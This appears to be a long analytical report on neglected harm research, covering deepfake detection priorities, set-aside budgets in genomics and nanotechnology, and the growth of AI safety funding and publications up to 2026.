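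The other growing harm is fraud. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. Much more often, scammers call ordinary families and use a cloned voice to pose as a grandchild in trouble or a kidnapped relative. Nobody has a good total for the losses. The FBI's annual reports show a rapidly growing number of complaints that mention synthetic media, but victims often don't file complaints, and older reports mixed voice cloning in with other kinds of business fraud.

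Much of this damage came too late to have influenced papers published by 2025. Convincing AI video barely existed before 2024, and a research project takes a year or more to reach print. People who thought carefully about deepfakes also failed to anticipate some of the damage. *The Deepfakes We Warned About Are Here* (2026) revisits a 2019 article by the same blogger and concludes that its warnings about misinformation held up well, but that he "completely missed" scams.

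Ignorance is a weaker excuse for researchers who specialized in deepfakes. They had known about sexual deepfakes since December 2017. In 2019, someone preparing a bid for SemaFor asked DARPA, the field's largest known funder, whether it wanted an alerting system for manipulation in telephone or video conferencing. DARPA answered in its *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) that the eventual users would "likely be interested in near-real-time capabilities". That was more than four years before the Arup fraud, yet Raza could not find one prominent paper devoted to the question.

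### The election disaster of 2024

Meanwhile, many people expected faked videos to disrupt elections. Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, two American law professors, had set out the policy case in a 2019 article whose title listed privacy first, then democracy and national security. Later discussion mostly took up the other two. The World Economic Forum's 2024 report on global risks ranked AI-driven misinformation as the leading risk for the next two years. The United States, India, Indonesia, Britain and the European Union were all due to vote in 2024.

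According to Raza, these elections produced no documented case in which a deepfake video decided the result. There were still many incidents, including a video circulated by Indonesian politicians' supporters that "revived" the dead dictator Suharto and a New Hampshire robocall that imitated President Biden's voice. A fake recording of the politician Michal Šimečka had appeared just before Slovakia's September 2023 election, while the media had to stay silent about the campaign. It is the most cited example of a deepfake that may have changed an outcome, and it was audio, whereas most detection research concerned video.

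"No documented case" has the same weakness as the reassurance about leaded petrol in 1925. A video that moved half a per cent of voters in a close race could easily escape notice. But forecasters predicted a catastrophe in which large numbers of people would be deceived and trust in video would collapse, and observers would have noticed a change that big. The forecast was wrong about 2024, but it could still prove right about a later election.

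### Why researchers stayed with the old threat

Raza gives three reasons why the field did not change course, and the most important is the benchmark. FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of real and manipulated face videos, set the template. Two of its creators, Justus Thies and Matthias Niessner, had also worked on Face2Face. Later datasets added newer forgery methods and harder examples but kept the same task of labeling a finished clip real or fake.

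For a graduate student choosing a project in 2025, using such a benchmark saves months of work. The data are ready to download, reviewers know the scoring method, and dozens of earlier results are available for comparison. A student who prefers to work on scam calls has to collect recordings, invent a test, defend it to sceptical reviewers and find somebody to compare results with, all before showing that the detector works. Each person in this chain behaves sensibly. Reviewers want results they can compare, and students need publications. Then every new paper on the old benchmark makes it a little more standard. (Peer review's general treatment of unfamiliar work is a subject for the comparison of cases.)

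Benchmarks also determine what counts as success. Deepfake researchers usually report a score called AUC, the probability that a detector finds a randomly chosen fake more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine clip. A detector with a high AUC can still be useless in practice. Suppose one phone call in 10,000 is a voice-clone scam, and a detector catches 95% of the scams but wrongly flags 5% of genuine calls, which would give it an AUC of about 0.95 or better. In a million calls, it would catch 95 of the 100 scams and raise 49,995 false alarms. Only about one alert in 530 would be correct, and people would soon switch the detector off. A researcher working on recorded clips, half of them fake, might never encounter this problem.

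Raza's next reason is that the data are hardest to get where the harm is worst. Researchers can freely share clips of actors and celebrities, but they cannot publish a collection of intimate images without harming the people in them again. Possessing child abuse imagery is a crime, so an ordinary laboratory cannot collect it. Phone companies and the police hold the recordings of scam calls.

This science is undoable only by the usual method of publishing a dataset and inviting everyone to compete. Raza describes other methods. Researchers can send their software to a hotline or platform that lawfully holds the material and get back only the scores. They can also run a rough first test on images of consenting adults under controlled conditions. These arrangements require lawyers and partners, which makes them slow for someone on a three-year contract.

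Raza's third explanation is that attention follows dramatic incidents. One fake video of a head of state prompts worldwide news coverage, hearings and calls for research proposals, whereas the humiliation of thousands of teenagers is reported once a year as a statistic. Raza asserts this without counting news stories or funding calls, so it is the least well supported of the three explanations. It also cannot account for MediFor's focus on propaganda, because DARPA designed that programme before any deepfake had made the news. The funder's mission explains that focus better, but Raza says little about who paid for the research. The two explanations are compatible, since DARPA funded work on one kind of problem early and the later publicity about elections gave nobody a reason to reconsider.

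### Objections to changing course

Raza takes most seriously the objection that political deepfakes may still cause a catastrophe. A decade without one does not rule it out, and video generators will be far better in the American election of 2028 than they were in 2024. She replies that she wants this research to continue, but wants the next dollar to go where there is already a great deal of harm and hardly any research. That is a good answer, given that 71% of the field's papers are about one threat.

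Raza asks funders to follow the harms that people recorded between 2022 and 2026. As a general rule, though, following recorded harm would lead funders to ignore early warnings and fund research too late every time. A funder who followed this rule in 1974 would have ignored CFCs. The better argument for studying intimate images and cloned voices is that people could foresee both harms well before the numbers rose. The later discussion of false alarms covers how to treat warnings about harms that never arrive.

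Another objection is that researchers prevented the disaster of 2024 by preparing for it. Raza answers that people caught the known fakes. Users and journalists identified the Suharto video, fact-checkers flagged the Slovak recording from its context, and investigators traced the robocall with the help of a subpoena. Where software played a part, it usually confirmed what somebody already suspected. The large platforms' transparency reports do not show that they used deepfake detectors widely enough to protect several national elections. She adds that nobody has produced a record of dangerous fakes that detectors suppressed. This point is less convincing, because a platform might block such a video without disclosing it, and a would-be forger who gave up would leave no record either. Still, there is no positive evidence that preparation prevented the disaster.

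Some researchers would rather abandon detection and rely on provenance, meaning cryptographic records that show where a genuine image came from. They argue that this is the lasting solution because forgers keep improving. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who specializes in detecting forgeries, told the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation that "the adversary will always win", and that good forensics can only make convincing fakes slower, riskier and harder to produce. But a record attached to authentic news footage does not help a mother decide whether the voice on the phone is her daughter's. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate will not label it, and messaging apps often strip such labels when they compress a picture.

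The hardest objection for Raza to answer is that these harms need policing, education and platform rules more than machine learning. Scammers succeed by frightening people, and a family can defend itself with an agreed code word. In the Korean schools, many of the pupils sharing the pictures presumably knew that they were fake, so they would have learned nothing from a perfect detector. Raza replies that AI tools multiplied these harms, and that schoolchildren could not have produced such images on this scale before. That is true, but a technology can cause a problem that more research on it is not the best way to solve, as leaded petrol did.

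She partly concedes the point in her proposals, which have little to do with the traditional question of whether something is real or fake. One is software that checks images on a victim's own device, so that she doesn't have to send them to a stranger. It would feed into services such as StopNCII.org, which turns an intimate picture into a digital fingerprint that platforms can use to block copies. Other proposals include checking a caller's voice against earlier samples of the real person, and spotting abuse from the way a file spreads between groups. Technical research could improve all of these, but each also needs a platform, a phone company or a hotline willing to use it.

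### Laws, platforms and funders in 2025 and 2026

Legislators moved faster than researchers. In May 2025 the United States adopted the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones. The act gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain has made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate child abuse imagery. In December 2025 the British government announced plans to outlaw apps that digitally undress people, according to IWF's *AI nudification app ban and on-device protections for children welcomed* (2025). Platforms have acted mainly after public anger. Early in 2026, for example, Elon Musk's company X restricted photo editing by its AI system Grok amid concern about sexualised images, according to a headline in The Independent's *Criminals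 using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos*.

One British change deals directly with the problem of data. Testers who try to make a model produce abuse imagery, to check whether its safeguards work, risk committing a crime, so the government has moved to let designated bodies such as the IWF run these tests. The IWF also wants companies to be required to evaluate their models before release. In a poll it published in March 2026, 78% of British adults agreed that companies should have to test for AI-related harms first. That requirement would shift part of the burden of proof onto developers, as Aub and Touart had wanted for leaded petrol.

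Funders have changed less. In March 2025 DARPA arranged for the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of a non-profit safety organization, to continue SemaFor's work. DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) describes that work, much as before, as detecting, attributing and characterizing AI-made media. A clearer change of direction came that July with *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025), which Australia and Canada led for a group of government bodies in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It lists AI-made intimate imagery among the most serious harms and recommends research on stopping models from generating it. It also notes that well-resourced companies do much of the existing work on such safeguards, and calls for more independent academic research. The agenda does not bind the network's members.

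Preventing a model from making these images avoids the weakness of detection, which works only after somebody has created one. But prevention works best for models that a company keeps on its own servers. Anyone who can download a model can train it further, and the network's agenda cites early evidence that even small, apparently harmless adjustments can weaken its safeguards. IWF analysts already see offenders building and sharing models of particular children.

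## Budgets reserved in advance for harm research in genomics and nanotechnology

DARPA paid for research on faked media early, but it chose the harms that mattered to its own mission. A set-aside reserves a fixed share of a technology programme's budget for research on that technology's harms, so the money is tied to the technology and researchers don't have to argue for it again every year. Human genetics in the United States has had a set-aside since 1990. American nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 billionths of a metre, had a weaker arrangement. Government agencies reported what they spent on safety research, but no law specified how much they had to spend.

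### A promise at a press conference

The Human Genome Project mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, was its first director at the NIH. At the October 1988 press conference announcing his appointment, he said that people already faced dilemmas about genetic privacy and that "we should devote real money to discussing these issues" (National Academies, *Society's Choices*, 1995). According to *Self-Critical Federal Science*, he was answering a reporter's question and committed 3 to 5% of the budget on his own authority.

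Planners had already discussed ethical problems in their reports on the project, and many people remembered that American states had once sterilized people in the name of eugenics. Still, Jean McEwen, who later directed the programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), said that it began "almost as an afterthought", according to the NIH's National Human Genome Research Institute, which runs it (NHGRI (2014)).

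*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) records that the NIH reserved 3% at first and 5% from 1991. The Department of Energy, the project's other American sponsor, reserved nothing until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989, and then settled on 3%. In 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum for the NIH programme. Spending rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $22 million in 2020, and ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) gives $23.53 million for 2023.

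### What the genome money bought

The 1990 call for proposals covered nine topics, including unfair treatment by insurers and employers, privacy, gene patents and the history of eugenics. By September 1991 the NIH had paid for 25 research grants and ten national conferences. By the end of fiscal year 1999, the two sponsors had spent about $76 million between them.

The clearest link between this money and a law is in health insurance. A task force set up under the programme sent its recommendations to the White House group planning health reform. The resulting bill failed, but a 1996 law stopped insurers from treating a genetic test result as a pre-existing condition in someone who was not ill. Dolan and colleagues also credit ELSI research with helping to produce the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars health insurers and employers from discriminating on genetic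 grounds. A federal advisory report that drew on the research was part of the evidence in the Supreme Court case that ended patents on natural human genes.

These claims of influence come partly from people with a stake in the programme, which since 2019 has funded the Stanford centre where Dolan works. Other people also lobbied for the 2008 act, and Congress might have passed it without the programme. But somebody had to work out in the early 1990s what an insurer could do with a test result, and Dolan and colleagues say that before the programme there was almost no literature on how to think about the social effects of a new technology.

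### The dispute of 1996

At first a working group of outside experts steered the programme. Besides advising on grants, it set up task forces and developed policy proposals. Early in 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. The group's chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in February, complaining that the genome centre was interfering with the group's budget and public positions. The sociologist Troy Duster, who temporarily replaced her, wanted the group to be autonomous. He thought it absurd to spend 95% of the money on sequencing and 5% on the social consequences, and suggested an even split.

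Collins answered that the group was not a free-standing commission and that its autonomy needed some limits. He and a colleague at the Department of Energy commissioned an outside review, which concluded that the group's mandate was too broad for any single body. The remaining members then resigned. Later advisory groups analysed grants and suggested priorities, while other federal committees took over the policy work.

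Andrews saw this as an attempt to curb the group's independence. There were also reasonable grounds for the change, because a research institute has no authority over insurers or testing companies, and a committee advising the health secretary was closer to people who had that authority. Dolan and colleagues take no position on the motive, but they doubt that many of the new committees were truly independent of the NIH's priorities.

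### Critics and defenders of the genome programme

Many critics thought the programme had too little effect on policy. In 1992 a committee of the House of Representatives recommended a separate advisory commission, because the programme was mainly designed to support academic research. Benowitz reports in *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress* that Paul Billings of Stanford thought the programme had fallen short of creating a "regulatory arena". The programme also had no power to slow anything down, so it could fund a study of a genetic test's risks but could not keep the test off the market.

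Watson may have wanted it that way. Andrews recalled him saying at a meeting that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". She had fallen out with the programme by the time she published this, and he may have been joking. But *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes him as saying of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked", which fits her account. Such cynicism from a founder suggests that nobody designed the programme to get in the project's way, though it doesn't make the research worthless.

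Defenders reply that a research programme should not have to show a direct effect on policy. They add that, unlike a commission, the programme is open to any American scholar with a good proposal and can keep up with the science year after year. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it leaves somebody else to act on the findings. It also fits poorly with the programme's original goals, which included developing "policy options", according to *We have never been ELSI researchers*.

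A more serious problem is that the scholars depend on the institute they study, so undone science can persist even within a budget meant to prevent it. The institute aims to bring genomics into the clinic, which requires thousands of volunteers and willing patients. A review in 2000 found very few legal, philosophical, sociological or economic analyses among the funded projects, and a lack of studies on the broader social effects of genetic knowledge. Dolan and colleagues suspect that work with no clinical use may get low priority, and that a new review might find gaps in research critical of genome science.

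Other critics make almost the opposite complaint, that scholars paid to study a technology's implications speculate about harms and exaggerate them. Both faults could be real, in different projects, but Dolan and colleagues report the complaints without measuring how common either fault is. Some bioethicists also worried that the money would draw scholars away from more pressing problems in medicine, and reserving money for one technology's harms is not evidence that those harms are the most worth studying.

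### Nanotechnology's safety budget

The US government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, mainly for its economic benefits. By 2006, 13 agencies were spending about $1.3 billion a year on nanotechnology research. The initiative coordinated them but had no money of its own and could not tell them what to fund. A 2003 law called for research on environmental and social concerns but did not reserve a fixed share of the budget for it.

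A nanomaterial's behaviour depends on its size and shape as well as its chemistry, so safety data on the ordinary form of a substance may not apply to its nanoscale form. Carbon nanotubes had inflamed the lungs of laboratory animals. Companies were already selling some 300 consumer products that they described as using nanotechnology.

Official spending on safety research rose for several years and then fell. The table's earlier figures come from two audits by Congress's Government Accountability Office, *Nanotechnology* (2008) and another in 2012. The later figures come from two National Science and Technology Council reports to Congress, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* (2024) and *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

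| Fiscal year | Reported safety research ($ million) | Share of nanotechnology research |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 37.7 | 3% |
| 2010 | 90 | 5% |
| 2023 | 52.9 | 2.4% |
| 2024 | 53.9 | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | 49.1 | 2.3% |
| 2026 (proposed) | 15.5 | 1.1% |

The figures from 2023 onwards are for a category called "responsible development", which may not match the earlier safety category exactly. The President requested $123.5 million for 2012, which was more than the 2010 figure.

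### Maynard's audit

Andrew Maynard co-chaired the government's working group on nanotechnology risks before he became chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington. Officials first claimed that agencies were spending $100 million a year on risk research. After criticism, they lowered the figure to $38.5 million but did not publish a list of the projects it covered.

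The group therefore compiled its own inventory of government-funded projects. Maynard (2006) reported in *Nanotechnology* that projects with any relevance to risk received $30.6 million a year, including work on applications and on unintentionally produced particles such as welding fumes. Projects specifically about the risks of engineered nanomaterials received only $10.8 million, about 1% of all federal funding for nanotechnology research.

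The National Science Foundation accounted for $21.5 million of the $27.7 million gap between Maynard's strict total and the official one. It reported $24.0 million of risk research, but Maynard counted only $2.5 million of that as highly relevant. The NSF exists to support basic science, so it is not surprising that its grants seldom dealt directly with safety. The two agencies whose job was to protect workers and the environment had only about $4 million of the highly relevant research between them.

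Some of the gap had innocent causes. The official figures covered a fiscal year and Maynard's a calendar year, some agencies gave his group little information, and the Environmental Protection Agency's official figure included three-year grants. Clayton Teague, who directed the government's coordinating office, said in Physics Today's *Nanotech risk research needs strategy, money* that spending on risk had grown steadily since 2001. That could be true even if his first and latest figures were both too high.

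### Six totals for one year

In 2008 the government published a strategy listing 246 projects, worth $68 million in 2006, as relevant to safety. Maynard (2008), in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, told Congress that only 62 of them were highly relevant and that these had received about $13 million. GAO had just checked the 119 projects behind the smaller official total of $37.7 million and found that 22 of them, worth about $7 million, were not mainly about risk. Many of these 22 used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards.

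| Research counted for 2006 | $ million | Share of $1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Government's list of 246 projects | 68 | 5.2% |
| Government's total for work mainly about risk | 37.7 | 2.9% |
| The same total without the projects GAO rejected | about 31 | 2.4% |
| Maynard's own inventory, highly or substantially relevant | 37.8 | 2.9% |
| Maynard's own inventory, highly relevant | 20.4 | 1.6% |
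| Government's list, highly relevant according to Maynard | 12.8 | 1.0% |

The government classified a project by its main purpose, while Maynard's group read the published abstract and rated how much the work would help assess a risk. When he compared $13 million with $68 million, he was comparing a total under the strictest definition with one under the loosest. The comparison also left out $7.6 million of highly relevant research that was in his inventory but not on the government's list, though he disclosed this in a footnote and an annex. When he included substantially relevant work, his total almost equalled the official one, although the two may not have covered the same projects.

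The government drew this criticism by printing the larger number prominently. *NNI's new strategy*, a critique by the Environmental Defense Fund, pointed out that the government had admitted in the fine print that some projects were tangential. One project on the list was called "Diffraction Studies of Glasses, Liquids, and Nanoclusters".

GAO blamed the reporting rules rather than dishonesty. Agencies had to put every project into one of a few categories. None suited research on a nanomaterial that removes poison from groundwater, so officials put it under environment, health and safety. The budget office reviewed only the totals. The rules also led to undercounting. The NIH did not report its research on delivering drugs with nanoparticles, although this research shows how such particles behave inside cells. GAO recommended better guidance, but in 2012 it found that the purpose of 18% of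 the projects it reviewed was still unclear, about the same proportion as it had rejected before.

Counting rules matter much more once a share is fixed. Maynard wanted Congress to require at least 10% of the nanotechnology budget to go to safety research, which would have been $130 million out of $1.3 billion. Agencies would have needed another $62 million if they used the list of 246 projects, or another $117 million under Maynard's strict count. The $55 million difference is more than the entire official safety budget for that year. An agency that falls short can either pay for new studies or relabel old ones at no cost. Proposals to reserve a fixed share of AI budgets face the same problem.

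Maynard's remedy was to publish every project with its cost and an assessment of its relevance, so that outsiders could dispute how projects were labelled. This is less necessary for the genome programme because a single office awards its grants. But a study of how to persuade people to donate their DNA could still count towards the 5%.

### Did knowledge arrive before damage?

The genome programme funded work on discrimination and privacy before genetic tests were common, and legislators had some of that research when they wrote the 1996 law. In nanotechnology, toxicologists had evidence of harm in animals before anyone documented an illness in people. Presidential advisers counted 791 papers worldwide on the health and environmental effects of engineered nanomaterials in 2009, up from 179 in 2005.

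However, the nanotechnology research did not closely match the products. Of the $7.9 million a year that Maynard traced to six common types of nanomaterial, $6.3 million went to carbon. Silver was in 30% of the consumer products on his group's list, almost as many as carbon, which was in 34%. Twenty-four projects examined effects on the lungs and none examined the gut, although food companies were experimenting with nanomaterials in packaging. Starting with the lungs made sense because workers inhale dust. No one had the authority to fill the gaps, so Maynard wanted a coordinator with power over funding. GAO was more satisfied with the existing cooperation between agencies, and thought top-down control would be hard to reconcile with how the government funds research.

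Little harm afterwards would not prove that either programme had worked. In 2006 there was no well-documented case of illness or environmental damage from engineered nanomaterials, but Maynard warned that nobody had set up the surveillance to find one. If few people have fallen ill since, the materials may have been harmless at ordinary doses, doctors may have missed the cases, or manufacturers may have learned from the research how to handle the materials safely. Genetic discrimination might have stayed rare without the 2008 act if insurers had found little profit in it. To credit the research, someone would have to show which finding changed which practice, and preferably compare the result with a place where the practice stayed the same.

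Apparent harms also need careful checking. In 2006, the standard cautionary tale about nanotechnology was Magic Nano, a household spray that turned out to contain no nanoparticles.

### A profession built on one funder

The genome programme's most lasting effect may be the people it trained. In 2020 it spent about $4 million, 18% of its budget, on training, including three university programmes for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. It has also supported research centres since 2004. ELSI scholars have written thousands of articles and books. Other countries have copied the model. The Dutch government earmarked 4% of a genomics budget in 2001, and Norwegian programmes on biotechnology and nanotechnology allocate 2 to 5%.

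A young scholar interested in genetic privacy in 1995 could apply to an office that wanted such proposals, whereas Fred Cohen could not get permission for his computer virus experiments. But ELSI research gained prestige slowly. The 2000 review found some scientists "indifferent or even hostile" to it. *Challenges and opportunities for ELSI early career researchers*, written 25 years into the programme, described it as only starting to emerge as a field in its own right, and noted continuing questions about whether funders influence what it studies.

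Researchers published many papers on nanotechnology safety, but they had no comparable institution of their own. They depended on several agencies, most of which had other priorities. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies workplace hazards, was an exception. In 2006 it spent its entire nanotechnology research budget on studying risk.

### What remained in 2025 and 2026

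The genome programme has continued for more than twenty years after the end of the project that created it. Its advisers reviewed a full analysis of its investments in September 2025, according to NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026). In May 2026, NHGRI proposed renewing its open call for research to "anticipate, identify, examine, and address" the implications of genomics (NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research* (2026)). NIH's *Inside Extramural* (2026) confirmed in August that the effect of genomics on society remained a priority, though the institute was going through staffing changes and issuing fewer calls on specific topics.

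Safety research on nanotechnology has fared worse. In 2023 presidential advisers recommended ending or substantially revising the 2003 law, arguing that the field had matured. Agencies finished updating their 2011 safety research strategy in 2024, but the President's budget for 2026 proposed cutting total nanotechnology research funding by 32% from the 2025 estimate, and funding for responsible development by 68%. NIOSH, which had an estimated $8.0 million for this work in 2025, would get nothing. These are only requests, and Congress may approve more, since it rejected most of the cut proposed for the NSF.

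The legal minimum probably explains much of why the NIH's ELSI programme continued while the Department of Energy's, which the 1993 law did not protect, closed. But the law protects only a percentage of the genome institute's grant budget. If Congress halved that budget, the institute could halve its ELSI spending and still comply.

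## Research on the risks of advanced AI

No law has reserved money for research on the dangers of advanced AI, as one did for genomics in 1993. For decades hardly anyone funded it. A few rich donors began funding it on a larger scale around 2015, companies and governments followed, and by 2026 about one paper in twelve at the leading machine-learning conferences dealt with AI safety. Most of this growth came before any AI system had caused large, visible damage on its own, so AI fits poorly with the view that research on a technology's harms has to wait until those harms occur.

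### Warnings before there was anything to test

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that machines might act too fast for people to correct them. He wrote that anyone who starts such a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Five years later the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines and would soon far surpass human intelligence. He thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

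Both men named a harm and gave a reason to expect it, so ignorance does not excuse the lack of research after 1960. But nobody in 1965 could run an experiment on the question, because no computer could pursue a goal outside a very narrow task. Although theorists could have done more, much of the missing research was not yet possible, so it would be unfair to count the whole half-century before the first large grants as neglect.

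The first organizations worked on philosophy and mathematics. What is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute opened in 2000 and turned to AI risk in 2005, the year the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. A 2026 history of the field lists 323 dated events, such as foundings, papers and grants, between 2005 and June 2026. Only nine are from before 2014, and the history lists almost no funding for those years. Its compiler covered the early period less thoroughly than the recent one, but probably would not have missed a large grant.

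### Donors and their fortunes

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, opened the first public competition for AI safety grants, funded mostly by Elon Musk. Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 shared about $7 million that summer. Given how many were turned away, lack of money was clearly holding some researchers back, although other applicants had probably relabelled existing work.

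Open Philanthropy, which spent the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, soon became the main funder. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its yearly spending on technical AI safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017 and peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. The 2017 figure includes a $30 million general-support grant to OpenAI; without it, the total is $13.2 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes OpenAI at the time as a little-known non-profit laboratory, but it went on to build some of the most powerful AI systems in the world.

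Estimates of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk depend on which work they include. The history puts its technical safety spending up to 2024 at about $305 million, while the Chronicle of Philanthropy credits it with more than $580 million for building a field of researchers on catastrophic AI risks, a wider category.

AI safety research took a risk by relying on a few wealthy donors. The charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave $18.7 million in named AI safety grants between February and August 2022. In November the exchange collapsed, the grants stopped, and some recipients had to return money.

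### A subject that seemed weird

Donors could pay researchers to study AI risk, but they could not make the subject respectable. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, recalls people asking a decade ago, "Why would you care about that?" As a funder, he has an interest in looking far-sighted, but public remarks from the period support him. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its 2015 "Luddite Award" to people who had raised alarms about AI. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, devoted part of his 2019 book *Human Compatible* to the ways colleagues dismissed the question. These examples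 show that ridicule was common among prominent people, but not how many researchers avoided the topic because of it.

Researchers changed how they described their work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2016, explained the subject through mundane accidents, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its objective doesn't include keeping vases intact. A student could now study machines that pursue the wrong goal without mentioning superintelligence, and could test ideas on small simulated agents.

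Specialists' support for AI safety research grew before publications on it did. Katja Grace and colleagues twice surveyed people who had published at two leading conferences. The share who said society should give this research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in the summer of 2022, according to their *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Only about a sixth of those invited replied to the second survey, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to answer. But ChatGPT cannot explain the rise, because OpenAI released it that November, months after the survey closed.

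ChatGPT probably explains much of what came next. It gave researchers a capable system to study and made the subject harder to dismiss as science fiction. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Young researchers who took up the topic after that were following two of the discipline's most famous members.

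### Companies and governments

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems cleverer than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured, over four years. Ten months later, in May 2024, the team's two leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it. The promised share was four times the genome programme's 5%, but no law protected it.

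In 2023 the British and American governments created AI safety institutes. Britain's began with a budget of £100 million. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and the American one dropped "Safety" from its name. The British institute also runs the Alignment Project, which pays for research outside the large companies. In February 2026 OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, bringing its total funding to more than £27 million. Each research project typically gets between £50,000 and £1 million, according to Business Today (2026). OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects were chosen, which is a better arrangement than the one Ethyl had with the Bureau of Mines.

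The 2026 history's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is doubtful. Many of its government figures are budgets that agencies announced for several years ahead, and it had no 2025 total for Coefficient Giving. According to a separate estimate from mid-2026, Coefficient gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025 alone, more than all the government programmes in the history combined. That estimate covers two of Coefficient's funds, one of which may also support work on other catastrophes.

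### Counting papers

The most thorough count of AI safety research covers all 55,794 papers accepted by the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, meaning research on misaligned or dangerous advanced systems; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields.

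| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Some papers are hard to classify. A paper on chatbots that invent facts might count as safety or as truthfulness. Authors who mention "safety" in an abstract because it is now fashionable will also raise the total, but misclassification could not plausibly turn nine papers into 999. The compilers published their rules and the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so anyone can dispute a decision, as Maynard wanted for nanotechnology. The count also misses reports, blog posts and rejected papers, which contain a good deal of safety research.

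Adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop small deliberate changes to an input from fooling a system, was the largest subfield in the early 2020s. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, passed it in 2023 and is now the largest, with 657 papers. Research on deception, monitoring and tests for dangerous abilities grew from almost nothing.

Most of the new authors came from outside the small group of safety donors and institutes. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to an organization or funder on the compilers' list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers the compilers could retrieve were, or about a sixth. The list is incomplete and some links are hard to spot, but the drop suggests that safety has become an ordinary subject for machine-learning researchers to choose.

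The evidence from company publications is more mixed. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety. This is weaker evidence than the conference count because titles contain less information than abstracts, a blog post can represent a week's work or a year's, and Anthropic's share may have fallen only because its product teams started to publish more.

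### Money and attention years apart

The 2026 history also compares grants with the number of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. It calculates how many preprints to expect from each subfield by multiplying the subfield's funding by the whole field's average number of preprints per dollar. Interpretability had about 37 times as many preprints as expected from its roughly $1 million in grants. In governance, by contrast, publications lagged behind grants, which rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023.

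The ratio of 37 is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because companies did much of the best-known interpretability research and a table of grants does not include the salaries they paid. The history also lists no itemized grants before 2024 for evaluations, which test what a model can do, although specialist organizations had been running them since 2022 and must have had funding for their staff. The timing is more informative than the ratios, because it shows that researchers often started on a question a year or two before funders created a programme for it.

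### People and total spending

An estimate from September 2025 put about 600 people in full-time technical work on AI safety and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. It covered staff at organizations devoted to AI safety. A researcher at one university centre objected that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. A member of another centre said that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on relevant questions. The estimated technical workforce doubled between 2022 and 2025, while safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744. Most of the people writing those papers must therefore work outside the organizations covered, or work on safety only part of the time.

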